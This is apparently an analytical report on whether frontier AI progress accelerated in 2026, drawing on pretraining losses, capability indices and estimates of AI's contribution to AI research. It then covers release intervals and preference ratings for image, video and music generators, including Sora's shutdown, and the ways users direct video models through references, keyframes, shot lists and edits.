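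dprkay's separate line for the smaller models climbs at 34.8 points a year, against 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Both can't continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. It looks as though Opus has been catching up, which would temporarily exaggerate Anthropic's pace for anyone who counts only Opus models. dprkay also allows that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

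### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI's loss figures concern base models only and so avoid many of the problems with benchmarks. The company published them for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected lines to them with a break in February 2026:

before the break: loss = L₀ − 0.022 × (t − t₀)

after the break: loss = L₀ − 0.156 × (t − t₀)

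Here t is time in years, t₀ is the date of the break and L₀ is the fitted loss on that date. The second slope is 7.1 times the first. In the nine months from February to the release of GPT-6.2 in November, the fitted loss fell by about 0.12. At the earlier rate, the same improvement would have taken more than five years.

The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss. The ratio, like the AECI speed-up, is only a rough estimate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR now gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

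OpenAI's losses only returned to GPT-4.5's level in April 2026, so roughly the first quarter of the fall since February regained a level it had reached a year earlier. A line through its best loss to date would therefore bend less sharply. The rest of the fall, about 0.09 in seven months, improved on its previous best and is still very fast by OpenAI's earlier standards.

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text into tokens differently from GPT-4o, and that OpenAI may not have corrected its data for this. That could distort the early part of the series but wouldn't explain a bend in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenization again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on.

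Anthropic's losses provide a partial check. They fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview, or about 0.016 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 they fell by about 0.022 a year, which is faster but far short of a sevenfold increase. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, but they suggest that much of the bend in OpenAI's curve is specific to OpenAI. METR reached a similar view when it updated its analysis in December, and attributed part of the difference to OpenAI's unusually flat record before 2026.

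### Why capability scores did not bend with the loss

METR found no break in OpenAI's capability scores in February 2026, on either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI). One might expect the scores to rise faster from then on if OpenAI's base models had begun improving several times faster.

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, shows the same steadiness on longer tasks. *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays METR's finding that abilities were still growing exponentially on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, its researchers considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

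On 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation for the mismatch in a short METR note, which Techkoll summarises. A model's score depends on the strength of its base model and on how well it uses its output. Post-training can teach a reasoning model to use its written steps for planning, checking and correcting itself. The ECI and the MCI let models write as much as they need, so they measure both abilities together, while pretraining loss measures only the strength of the base model.

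Suppose a developer's score rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, 2 of those points come from better base models and 12 from better use of output. In 2026, 10 come from better base models and 4 from better use of output. The score rises at the same rate in both years, although the gain from base models is five times as large in 2026.

METR called this a possible explanation and published it as a note, which gets less review than its reports. The explanation fits what is known about OpenAI, which got large gains from reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 while its losses barely moved. Its weakness is that the two contributions have to offset each other rather neatly. A shortage of hard benchmarks might also hide a bend. In April, Anthropic already had few tests hard enough for Mythos Preview, and an index of mostly easier tests rises slowly when the best models improve.

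### Four explanations

People have proposed at least four causes for these jumps, and each leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | Capability scores | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| A larger base model | One step up, then the old slope | One drop, then the old slope |
| Two years of delayed research arriving at once | A temporary gain, if any | A fast fall that slows once the backlog runs out |
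| Each developer scaled up reinforcement learning once | One lasting increase in slope per developer | Little change |
| AI is speeding up AI research | A slope that keeps getting steeper | A faster fall without faster growth in compute |

The first explanation accounts well for Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7, but it does not easily account for the autumn models or for METR's finding that growth in Anthropic's training compute did not speed up. To reconcile it with METR's finding, dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview was on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it.

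The second comes from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, and concerns only OpenAI. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a new model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, OpenAI could apply its stored-up improvements and use computing power it had been unable to put into larger runs. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI could therefore have fitted in several overlapping runs, each bigger than the last.

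gw considers this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. It does account for the flat years as well as the fall, which the other explanations don't. The timing is slightly off, because OpenAI's losses had already begun to improve with GPT-5.3 in February, but a month or two hardly matters with so few models. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to OpenAI's long-run pace than either of METR's slopes. Nearly all of the improvement since GPT-4 came in 2026. Spread over the three years and eight months since March 2023, it amounts to about 0.03 a year.

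The third explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the industry-wide acceleration Epoch AI found in that year was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when the slope of their trend roughly doubled too. On this account, the two companies each sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice to four times its old pace. nostalgebraist therefore questions why Anthropic's acceleration should need a new cause.

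Davidson and METR's point about compute doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, since a company can move a larger share of its compute into reinforcement learning while the total grows at the usual rate. A better objection is that Anthropic had already made a large gain from reasoning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, whereas the explanation requires the main expansion to have come more than half a year later. It also can't explain OpenAI's losses, which don't reflect reinforcement learning, but it is compatible with gw's account because the two deal with different companies.

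### How much AI contributed

In April, Anthropic rejected the idea that AI had doubled its pace. It interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview, who said they had achieved them without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

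Anthropic added that the trend up to Mythos Preview could reflect only help from earlier models. Evidence of Mythos Preview's own help would have to come from its successors. By July, Anthropic reported a meaningful acceleration from AI, though less than a sustained doubling. The gains were mostly in engineering and less in research judgment, and METR's tests in November were consistent with that pattern.

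In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR went further than Anthropic had and considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In its main assessment, METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, while non-AI factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR was quite unsure about the share, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for the estimate.

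The claim requires more of AI than a doubling might suggest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress comes from more training compute as well as from better methods. Let compute contribute c to yearly progress and methods contribute m. If compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve k times as fast for overall progress to double:

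c + k × m = 2 × (c + m), so k = 2 + c/m

If compute contributes half as much as methods, k is 2.5, and if they contribute equally, k is 3. Cotra gets the same range. She then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally for finding better methods. With no extra compute for experiments, labour has to grow by a factor of k squared, or about six to nine. She widens this range to four to nine to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. She then raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as research advances.

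Anthropic staff informally put the boost from their internal models at about 12 times, which would be enough. But in April, when staff had reported a boost of about four times, the company estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that, or a boost of about 40. By the formula above, that estimate gives labour only a little more than half the weight that Cotra gives it. With that weight, a 12-fold boost would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far researchers can get without more compute, which people's guesses about their own productivity can't settle.

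Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. If AI caused most of the doubling, then extra research labour can help even without faster growth in training compute. He still considers a later compute bottleneck very plausible.

AI may also not yet be good enough at real research to have such an effect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This suggests that a jump in an index may not mean an equal jump in useful work, though Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, and AI could still save researchers a lot of time on short tasks.

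The timing also fits poorly with METR's account. Anthropic's slope changed in late 2025, but Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development as late as February 2026. If non-AI factors started the acceleration and AI now sustains most of it, AI must have taken over at about the time the other factors faded, with no visible change in the trend. This is possible, and METR saw evidence that outsiders can't check. Based on the public evidence, nostalgebraist's single-cause explanation is simpler, though AI probably added a growing but unknown amount to the acceleration during 2026.

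### Which releases would separate the explanations

Anthropic's next top model will be one test of whether the jump was a one-off step. In November, the strongest of the company's unreleased models scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. A released model should reach that level in early February 2027 at 28.8 points a year, or in mid-May at the old rate of 13.6. A February release would count against a one-off step, but a late release would be harder to interpret because Anthropic might delay a model for safety reasons.

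Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, which also provides a useful test of what is driving its models' gains. If new base models have been driving them, its models' scores should rise more slowly for a while in 2027, around when the postponed model would otherwise have been ready. The delay should matter much less if the gains come mainly from reinforcement learning.

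For OpenAI, the most informative measurement would be the loss of a model released around May 2027, six months after GPT-6.2. METR's recent slope implies a further fall of about 0.08, while the earlier slope implies about 0.01. gw's account predicts a fall closer to 0.01 once OpenAI has worked through its backlog. If loss kept falling at the faster rate, that would favour AI-driven research as the explanation, unless OpenAI's training compute had also begun to grow faster.

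OpenAI's ECI scores could distinguish nostalgebraist's explanation from the AI-driven one. OpenAI has already had its speed-up from reinforcement learning, so nostalgebraist's explanation implies that its slope should stay roughly the same. If AI is speeding up research in general, OpenAI's slope should rise a second time, since its researchers also use strong AI agents. A rise at a developer that had not yet scaled up reinforcement learning would be little help in choosing between the explanations, because it would fit both.

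Someone could test METR's December explanation by running OpenAI's existing models on the same questions and allowing each only a short answer, with no written reasoning. If METR is right, the scores should be nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then rise steeply from GPT-5.3, just as the losses were nearly flat and then fell steeply.

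## How often do image, video and music generators get new versions?

Image, video and music generators typically get a new main version every five to ten months, compared with about every two months for GPT and Claude Opus. Runway has released video models more often over time, Suno has released music models at a steady pace, Midjourney has slowed its image model releases, and OpenAI ended its video generator, Sora. Google now has the shortest intervals in video, at 10 to 14 weeks, but only if its Gemini Omni models count as successors to Veo.

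### Eight version histories

The dates below are those of the first public announcement or launch, and the intervals are rounded to whole months.

| Family | Main versions | Intervals in months | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo (Google, video) | 1 (May 2024), 2 (Dec 2024), 3 (May 2025), 3.1 (Oct 2025) | 7, 5, 5 | Faster, then renamed |
| Runway Gen (video) | Gen-2 (Mar 2023), Gen-3 Alpha (June 2024), Gen-4 (Mar 2025), Gen-4.5 (Dec 2025) | 15, 9, 8 | Faster |
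| Kling (Kuaishou, video) | 1.0 (June 2024), 2.0 (Apr 2025), 3.0 (Feb 2026), 4.0 (Oct 2026) | 10, 10, 8 | Roughly steady |
| Seedance (ByteDance, video) | 1.0 (June 2025), 1.5 Pro (Dec 2025), 2.0 (Feb 2026), 2.5 (July 2026) | 6, 2, 6 | No trend |
| Sora (OpenAI, video) | Preview (Feb 2024), public version (Dec 2024), Sora 2 (Sept 2025) | 10, 10 | Stopped |
| DALL-E and GPT Image (OpenAI, images) | DALL-E (Jan 2021), DALL-E 2 (Apr 2022), DALL-E 3 (Sept 2023), GPT-4o images (Mar 2025), GPT Image 1.5 (Dec 2025) | 15, 17, 18, 9 | Faster at the end |
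| Midjourney (images) | V4 (Nov 2022), V5 (Mar 2023), V6 (Dec 2023), V7 (Apr 2025) | 4, 9, 15 | Slower |
| Suno (music) | v3 (Mar 2024), v3.5 (May 2024), v4 (Nov 2024), v4.5 (May 2025), v5 (Sept 2025) | 2, 6, 5, 5 | Steady since v3.5 |

The 2026 dates for Kling and Seedance come from *AI video model release tracker (2026)* (Li, 2026). Li runs Magic Hour, a company that sells access to video models, and lists only releases that an official source confirms. Between Kling 1.0 and 3.0, Kuaishou also released versions 1.5, 1.6, 2.1, 2.5 Turbo and 2.6, an average of one update every 87 days. Li's list, which is selective, includes no Kling release in the 252 days between 3.0 and 4.0. Kling's releases therefore sped up slightly if only whole versions count, but slowed to about a third of their earlier pace if every version counts and Li's list is complete.

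Midjourney's releases slowed whether or not point versions are counted. Including versions 5.1, 5.2 and 6.1 shortens the intervals, but they still lengthen from under two months in spring 2023 to about eight months before V7. Midjourney initially stayed competitive despite the slowdown. *Image Generators in the Arena* reports that V6 beat more than a dozen rivals when Artificial Analysis opened its image leaderboard.

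As with language models, how often a new version appears depends on whether all tiers are counted together. Google's image family, Nano Banana, had five launches between August 2025 and October 2026, about one every 100 days, but these included a larger Pro model and a cheaper Lite model. People using the standard model waited 184 days for Nano Banana 2 and another 222 for Nano Banana 2.1, according to dates in Google's developer changelog (2026).

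### What the new versions could do

The clearest gains in video are in clip length, because it is easily measured in seconds. Google's Veo 3.1 offered clips of 4, 6 or 8 seconds in October 2025. Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 reached 15 seconds in February 2026, Seedance 2.5 reached 30 seconds in July, and Kling 4.0 did so in October. OpenAI's most expensive Sora tier had already offered 25 seconds, so the longest clip available from any developer grew much less than the limits within these families.

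Most video model families added sound over about seven months. Veo 3 did so in May 2025, when most generators still produced silent clips. Sora 2 followed in September, and Kling 2.6 and Seedance 1.5 Pro in December. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025) describes how Veo 3.1 improved on Veo 3's conversations and synchronised sound effects.

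Runway's Gen-4 was a large step because it could use a reference picture to keep the same character across separate shots, which earlier versions did poorly. Seedance 1.0 could produce several shots in one pass. By November 2026, MAGI-2, from the Chinese company Sand.ai, could combine most of these abilities. It makes up to 30 seconds of 1080p video with sound, cuts between shots, and accepts up to 20 reference files, according to *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布* (杨, 2026).

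Song length is a similar measure for music generators. Suno's v3 made songs of about two minutes, v3.5 extended this to four, and v4.5 to eight. Google's Lyria 3 could already make full-length songs when it reached developers in March 2026. Lyria 3.5 followed 162 days later, with finer control over a song's length and structure.

A newer model can also be worse in one respect. Google added 4K output to Veo in January 2026, but the first Omni model it released to developers, in June, produced only 720p, though it added the ability to edit a video through conversation. Omni 1.1 brought back 1080p and 4K in August by upscaling lower-resolution video.

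### How a new name breaks a series

Google announced Gemini Omni Flash on 19 May 2026 and began replacing Veo with it. The table treats the two as one series and gives both the announcement date and the date on which developers got access:

| Model | Announced | Days since previous | Open to developers | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | 14 May 2024 | – | – | – |
| Veo 2 | 16 Dec 2024 | 216 | 9 Apr 2025 | – |
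| Veo 3 | 20 May 2025 | 155 | 17 July 2025 | 99 |
| Veo 3.1 | 15 Oct 2025 | 148 | 15 Oct 2025 | 90 |
| Omni Flash | 19 May 2026 | 216 | 30 June 2026 | 258 |
| Omni 1.1 Flash | 27 Aug 2026 | 100 | 27 Aug 2026 | 58 |
| Omni 1.2 Flash | 5 Nov 2026 | 70 | 5 Nov 2026 | 70 |

Google's measured release rate depends on whether Omni is counted as a continuation of Veo. Counted alone, Veo appears to have stalled. On 5 December 2026, Veo 3.1 was 416 days old, and Google had since added only a cheaper Lite version. Omni alone has two intervals between releases, averaging 85 days. Together, the two series have six intervals averaging 151 days, and the last two are the shortest. The latest interval is shorter than the one before it if measured between announcements, but longer if measured between developer releases.

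There are good reasons to treat Veo and Omni as one family. Google's product page, *Gemini Omni*, describes Omni 1.1 Flash as the replacement for Veo 3.1 in the Gemini app. Google ended developers' access to Veo 2 and Veo 3 through the Gemini API on 30 June 2026, the day Omni Flash became available there, and closed the Veo 3.1 previews on 22 October.

But Omni is also a different kind of product. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Omni Flash*, describes a single network that takes in text, images, audio and video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* says that later Omni models will also produce images and audio, which would make the family overlap with Nano Banana and Lyria. Omni has only partly replaced Veo, since Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1* still offers that model to businesses as the latest Veo model.

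To measure how long users wait for a new version, the best rule is probably to count one model as another's successor if the developer withdraws the old model and sends its users to the new one, even if the names differ. Under this rule, Omni succeeds Veo, and OpenAI's later image models succeed DALL-E 3. Judged by name alone, OpenAI's models look like one family that ended in 2023 and another that began in 2025. The rule is less suitable for measuring technical progress, because the new model may improve on the old one only in some ways.

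Nano Banana has the opposite problem, because its name became official only after earlier models had been released. *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* explains that the name was a placeholder codename for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which went live in August 2025. By October 2026, it was part of an official model name, Gemini Nano Banana 2.1. A program that sorted the releases by technical identifier would treat Nano Banana 2.1 as the first of its family.

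### What preference ratings can show

The main public record of video quality is a leaderboard of preference ratings. Its leaders over a year were:

| Date | Leading developer | Top rating | Models rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Google | 1,383 | 26 |
| 6 March 2026 | Google | 1,381 | 37 |
| 12 May 2026 | ByteDance | 1,457 | 39 |
| 1 December 2026 | Google | 1,541 | 51 |

The first row comes from LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) and the others from Arena (2026), which is LMArena's new name. CodeSOTA (2026) identifies the March leader as a version of Veo 3.1 with sound. ByteDance's entry in May was probably Seedance 2.0, and the December leader is Omni 1.2 Flash.

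The top rating rose by 158 points in a year. If both ratings were on one fixed scale, voters would prefer the newer leader to the older one in about 71% of comparisons. The scale isn't fixed, though, because the win-rate formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 100 points to every model would leave its predictions unchanged, so the organisers set the overall level by convention. The estimates for old models also move as new models and votes arrive.

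Ratings shift even for models that presumably stayed the same. OpenAI's higher-rated entry, Sora 2 Pro, rose from 1,356 in December to 1,367 in March. Google's leader had 1,381 in March, but by May no Google model had more than 1,372. These changes are within the error bars and much smaller than the year's rise of 158 points, but they are large enough to make a ten-point gain between two dates meaningless.

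The gap between two models also depends on what voters are judging. In mid-2026, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1,211 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Reka's *Where models stand* reproduces another of the firm's video leaderboards, where HappyHorse led Seedance by 97 points, enough to win 64% of comparisons. Seedance may have done better on the first board because it handles sound well, though the two boards may also have different dates. Seedance led Kling 3.0 by 118 points on the first board and by 23 on the second.

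Comparing versions on the same leaderboard on the same day avoids distortion from a shifting scale. On 1 December, Arena scored the original Omni Flash at 1,511 points, version 1.1 at 1,514 and version 1.2 at 1,541. The first gain implies no visible improvement, and the second implies that version 1.2 has a 54% win rate against version 1.1. Google's two fast updates together gained about 30 points, less than half of the rise between March and May, when ByteDance took the lead.

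When extending a clip, Omni 1.1 could use up to ten seconds of earlier footage, while previous models used only the last second, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. A vote on two short clips can't measure this improvement. The same may be true of Seedance 2.5, which doubled the maximum clip length but ranked seventh in mid-November, one place below Seedance 2.0, as IT之家 reported.

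A top image rating can become ordinary within months, though the same caution about comparing dates applies. In February 2026 the highest-rated image model was GPT Image 1.5, with 1,248 points, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). At the end of November, IT之家 reported that ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5 ranked only eleventh with 1,296 points.

### The end of Sora

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 with clips of up to a minute, far longer than most rivals could produce, and opened a version to paying users that December. Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, with an app that let people put themselves into short videos. The app passed a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT had, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Developers got access to Sora 2 on 6 October.

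Interest faded after that. Users had made deepfakes of celebrities, living and dead, and OpenAI responded by requiring consent to use a person's likeness or voice. MacRumors thinks the restrictions caused some of the decline in interest. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell by more than half.

OpenAI was still improving Sora shortly before discontinuing it. TechInformed (2026) reports that the company added longer clips, 1080p output and video extension for developers on 12 March 2026, and an editor for the app on 19 March. Five days later, OpenAI announced the closure. *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (OpenAI, 2026) lists 26 April as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September as the scheduled end of developer access. These dates gave the public 208 days of access to Sora 2 and developers just under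 a year.

The reported reasons are mostly money and computing power. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, puts Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day. With fewer than half a million daily users, that is more than $2 per user per day, or over $60 a month. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month at the time. The loss and user figures may not cover exactly the same period, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

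OpenAI also wanted Sora's computing power for other work. Before announcing the closure, it reportedly moved that computing power to Spud, a new model for coding and business products that is also mentioned in explanations of the company's pretraining recovery. The Sora team had proposed training another video model to run inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided against it because of the cost. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the researchers would continue with "world simulation research to advance robotics".

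Closing the failing app also ended OpenAI's partnership with Disney, which had planned to license characters to OpenAI, invest up to $1 billion and show Sora videos on its streaming service.

Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on Artificial Analysis' board at the time of the closure, which suggests that Sora was falling behind, but it was fourth on Arena's board in March, 14 points behind the leader and within the margin of error. With a gap that small, voters would still have preferred its clip over the leader's in 48% of comparisons. By May, ByteDance led it by 89 points, so OpenAI would have needed a new model soon to remain competitive. Weak capability may therefore have contributed to the closure by making the next version a necessary expense, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI declined to pay for one when it was spending heavily on language models.

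Nothing in Sora's release intervals pointed to this. The two completed intervals were 298 and 295 days, and a third of similar length would have put Sora 3 in late July 2026.

### Why are the intervals longer than for language models?

According to Google's developer changelog, four successive versions of Gemini Flash, its fast language model, became generally available in 2026 at intervals of 63, 23 and 20 days. Over roughly the same months, the gaps between Omni Flash video models were longer, at 100 and 70 days. The standard Nano Banana image model went 222 days between versions.

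At the top of the range, though, Gemini 4 Argon reached developers 236 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, the previous top language model on the list. So even at Google, media models aren't always slower to update, and much of the contrast with language models comes from the fast turnover of one language model tier.

The remaining difference may exist because post-training is harder to repeat for media. Developers can check code automatically, but they have no reliable automatic test for whether a fight scene looks convincing, so they rely on people's votes or on models trained to imitate those votes. If this slows media models down, their new versions should need a new base model more often.

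MAGI-2 fits that expectation. Sand.ai enlarged the model from 114 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in the preview to 480 billion and used about three times as much training data. It also kept difficult footage, such as crowded scenes and frequent cuts, in the pretraining data to leave fewer basic faults to repair in post-training. Google's quick Omni updates may be a counterexample, since intervals of 70 and 100 days leave little time to develop a new base model unless work on successive versions overlaps.

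A second explanation is that companies that also sell language models give those models priority over video when allocating chips. Sora's closure is strong evidence that this can happen. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* describes a wider shift of OpenAI's computing power towards coding tools and business customers. But if this were the main reason everywhere, companies without a large language model should release new versions faster. Runway took eight months to get from Gen-4 to Gen-4.5 and Midjourney took 15 to get from V6 to V7, while ByteDance and Google, which make both kinds of model, had shorter intervals. Specialists also have much less computing power in total, so a shortage of chips could still be slowing them down, even without internal competition from language models.

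Weak competition is the least convincing explanation. From 31 July to 25 November 2026, ByteDance, MiniMax, Lightricks, Google, Kuaishou and Sand.ai launched seven video models on six dates, an average of 23 days apart. Google's Omni 1.2 Flash came with 15-second clips and a 30% price cut (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). A buyer willing to switch suppliers could have tried a new video model every three or four weeks, while one who stayed with Kling waited more than eight months for version 4.0.

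## How does a generator take direction over many steps?

A user directs a generator by supplying other inputs with the prompt, such as a photo of a character, a rough animation of the camera's path, or the previous version of a clip with a request to change it. Each input narrows what the model can produce, so the user can keep the parts that work and redo the others. Researchers have also built agents in which a language model directs the generator, and some can make films about four minutes long. But faces and rooms still change between shots, and pictures deteriorate after many edits.

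### Picking from separate attempts

In single-output generation, one prompt gives one finished image, clip or track, which the user keeps or discards. Each run starts from fresh noise, so nothing from a good attempt carries over to the next. If the user would accept any one attempt with probability p, then

chance of at least one acceptable result in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% with five attempts and 89% with ten. Repeated attempts work well for a user who wants something broadly right, but they are a bad way to make corrections. Someone who likes everything in a clip except the colour of a coat can only change the prompt and run it again, which may also replace the actor and the street.

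In *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, a Chinese review of Kling 4.0, 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) describes the old routine as generating a few seconds, choosing a few seconds and piecing the fragments together. Picking from several attempts is still common. Google sells 360p drafts from Omni 1.1 for a third of the 720p price and suggests making three or four, varying one thing at a time.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that in production, characters, places and style have to stay the same from one shot to the next, and that users need to direct the camera and change one thing without altering anything else.

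### Reference images, clips and sounds

Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips in one request, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Luma AI's *Intro to Seedance 2.5* explains that an image can set a character's face, clothes or surroundings, a video clip can set a dance or a camera move, and an audio clip can set a voice or a rhythm.

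*SkyReels-V4* (2026), the technical report on a video model, describes two routes by which a reference image influences the result. In one, a language model that can process images converts the reference and the prompt together into numbers that represent their meaning. This can connect "the woman in the red coat" to the right person in the photo, but it loses fine detail.

The second route keeps the detail of the reference image. The video network uses self-attention, which compares each small patch of the video with the other patches and passes information between those that match. SkyReels-V4 includes patches of the reference image in this comparison, so a patch of cheek in the new video can take information directly from the cheek in the photo. The reference patches get position numbers offset from those of the video, which lets the network distinguish them from the frames it has to generate.

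Sound references work in a similar way. *UniAVGen* (2025) generates sound and picture together, and takes the speaker's timbre from a recording. It keeps that recording out of the exchange between the audio and video halves of the network so that the picture doesn't alter the voice.

A user who supplies many references also has to specify what each one controls. ByteDance's example prompt for a concert assigns 18 images, including one for the hall, one for the singer and four for the choir. *ReBind* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in editing with several references is the instruction, not the generator. It trains a model to write detailed instructions that name the reference for each element.

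### Fixed frames, camera moves and motion

Users can also supply particular frames. Omni 1.1 takes a first and a last frame and generates the video between them. *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (杨, 2026) reports that Kling 4.0 accepts up to ten keyframes. A common method fills in the missing frames by starting them as noise while keeping the supplied frames clean. The network processes all the frames together, so the clean ones constrain the noisy ones.

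Two frames fix where a movement starts and ends but not its path, and words describe paths poorly. *Neural Rendering Compiler* (2026) gets around this by programming an animation of plain grey shapes and giving it to the video model as a reference. The animation can specify how far an object moves, how often it turns, when an event happens and what the camera does. Another option is a depth video, in which each pixel records its distance from the camera.

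ByteDance calls such a grey animation a clay render. The user builds the scene from untextured 3D models, which set the poses, motion paths and camera angles. A separate picture sets the materials and light. Kling 4.0 accepts both clay renders and depth videos. Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts* describes a simpler version for Omni, in which the user draws doodles to show how individual elements should move.

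A control that a developer advertises may not be available through every interface. *Neural Rendering Compiler* could not use grey animations or depth videos with Seedance 2.5 through the interface it tested.

### Shot lists

A shot list tells the model what to show and when, for example a close-up from 0 to 4 seconds and a view from above from 4 to 7. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MSBench*, tested how well 14 video systems follow such lists from text alone. They wrote 300 short scripts, each giving the timing, content and camera settings of every shot and the transition to the next. Other models then checked the 3,950 resulting videos against the scripts. These are some of the scores, out of 100, on scripts of 4 or 8 seconds:

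| System | Requested transitions present | Right type of transition | Cut timing | Camera | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 97 | 80 | 70 | 58 | 80 |
| MiniMax H3 | 95 | 90 | 60 | 56 | 79 |
| Kling 3.0 | 97 | 40 | 82 | 58 | 74 |
| Veo 3.1 | 87 | 83 | 51 | 40 | 71 |
| Kling 2.6 | 35 | 35 | 32 | 30 | 54 |

Kling 3.0 was much better than Kling 2.6 at cutting when asked, but worse at gradual transitions such as dissolves. It produced the right type of gradual transition 3.6% of the time, down from 17.5%. Kling 3.0 scored 39.7 for transition type, just above the 37.5 that a system would score by turning every transition into a hard cut.

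Older models often fail to follow shot lists, largely because developers typically split training videos at every cut, which leaves few cuts in the training data. These models produced the right number of shots in 32% of two-shot scripts and 5% of four-shot scripts, compared with 81% and 60% for newer models designed for several shots. The four older models and two of the newer ones also made fewer cuts when the location stayed the same, which is a problem for an ordinary conversation filmed from two sides.

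Camera instructions work best for common shots. Eye-level views scored 76 and static shots 74, while tracking shots scored 27 and tilted angles 14.

A system's aesthetic rank had almost no correlation with its overall rank (0.08). The overall ranking agreed well with people's preferences, with a correlation of 0.87. Huang and colleagues did not test Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 or Google's Omni models, so the best current systems may do better.

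### Editing and extending

To edit by instruction, the user supplies an existing image or clip and asks for a change. The model typically regenerates the whole image or clip, using the old version as a reference, so other parts may change too. ByteDance lets users restrict a change to certain seconds, or change only the camera movement while keeping the characters and actions. Other video models can't edit a whole film at once, and *CraftTrace* (2026) notes that some require the user to cut out the relevant clips first and write a prompt for each.

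An interface can help by recording which decisions are final. *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* (2026) presents VideoMaker, in which creators confirm "seeds" such as script keywords or style images. The AI keeps those fixed and proposes options for whatever is still undecided.

To extend a clip, the model takes the last few seconds as context and generates what follows. Omni 1.1 adds ten seconds at a time, up to 40 seconds in total, and Kling 4.0 can continue a clip to two minutes.

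### Why redoing one shot at a time helps so much

Suppose a film needs ten shots, each comes out acceptable with probability 0.5, and the shots are independent. A user who generates the whole film in one pass gets ten good shots with probability 0.5¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts. That means 10,240 shot generations on average. A user who keeps the good shots and redoes only the bad ones needs two attempts per shot on average, or 20 in total. For n shots that each succeed with probability p,

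redoing the whole film: n / pⁿ shot generations

redoing only the bad shots: n / p shot generations

If the user regenerates all the remaining bad shots together, the film takes 4.7 rounds on average.

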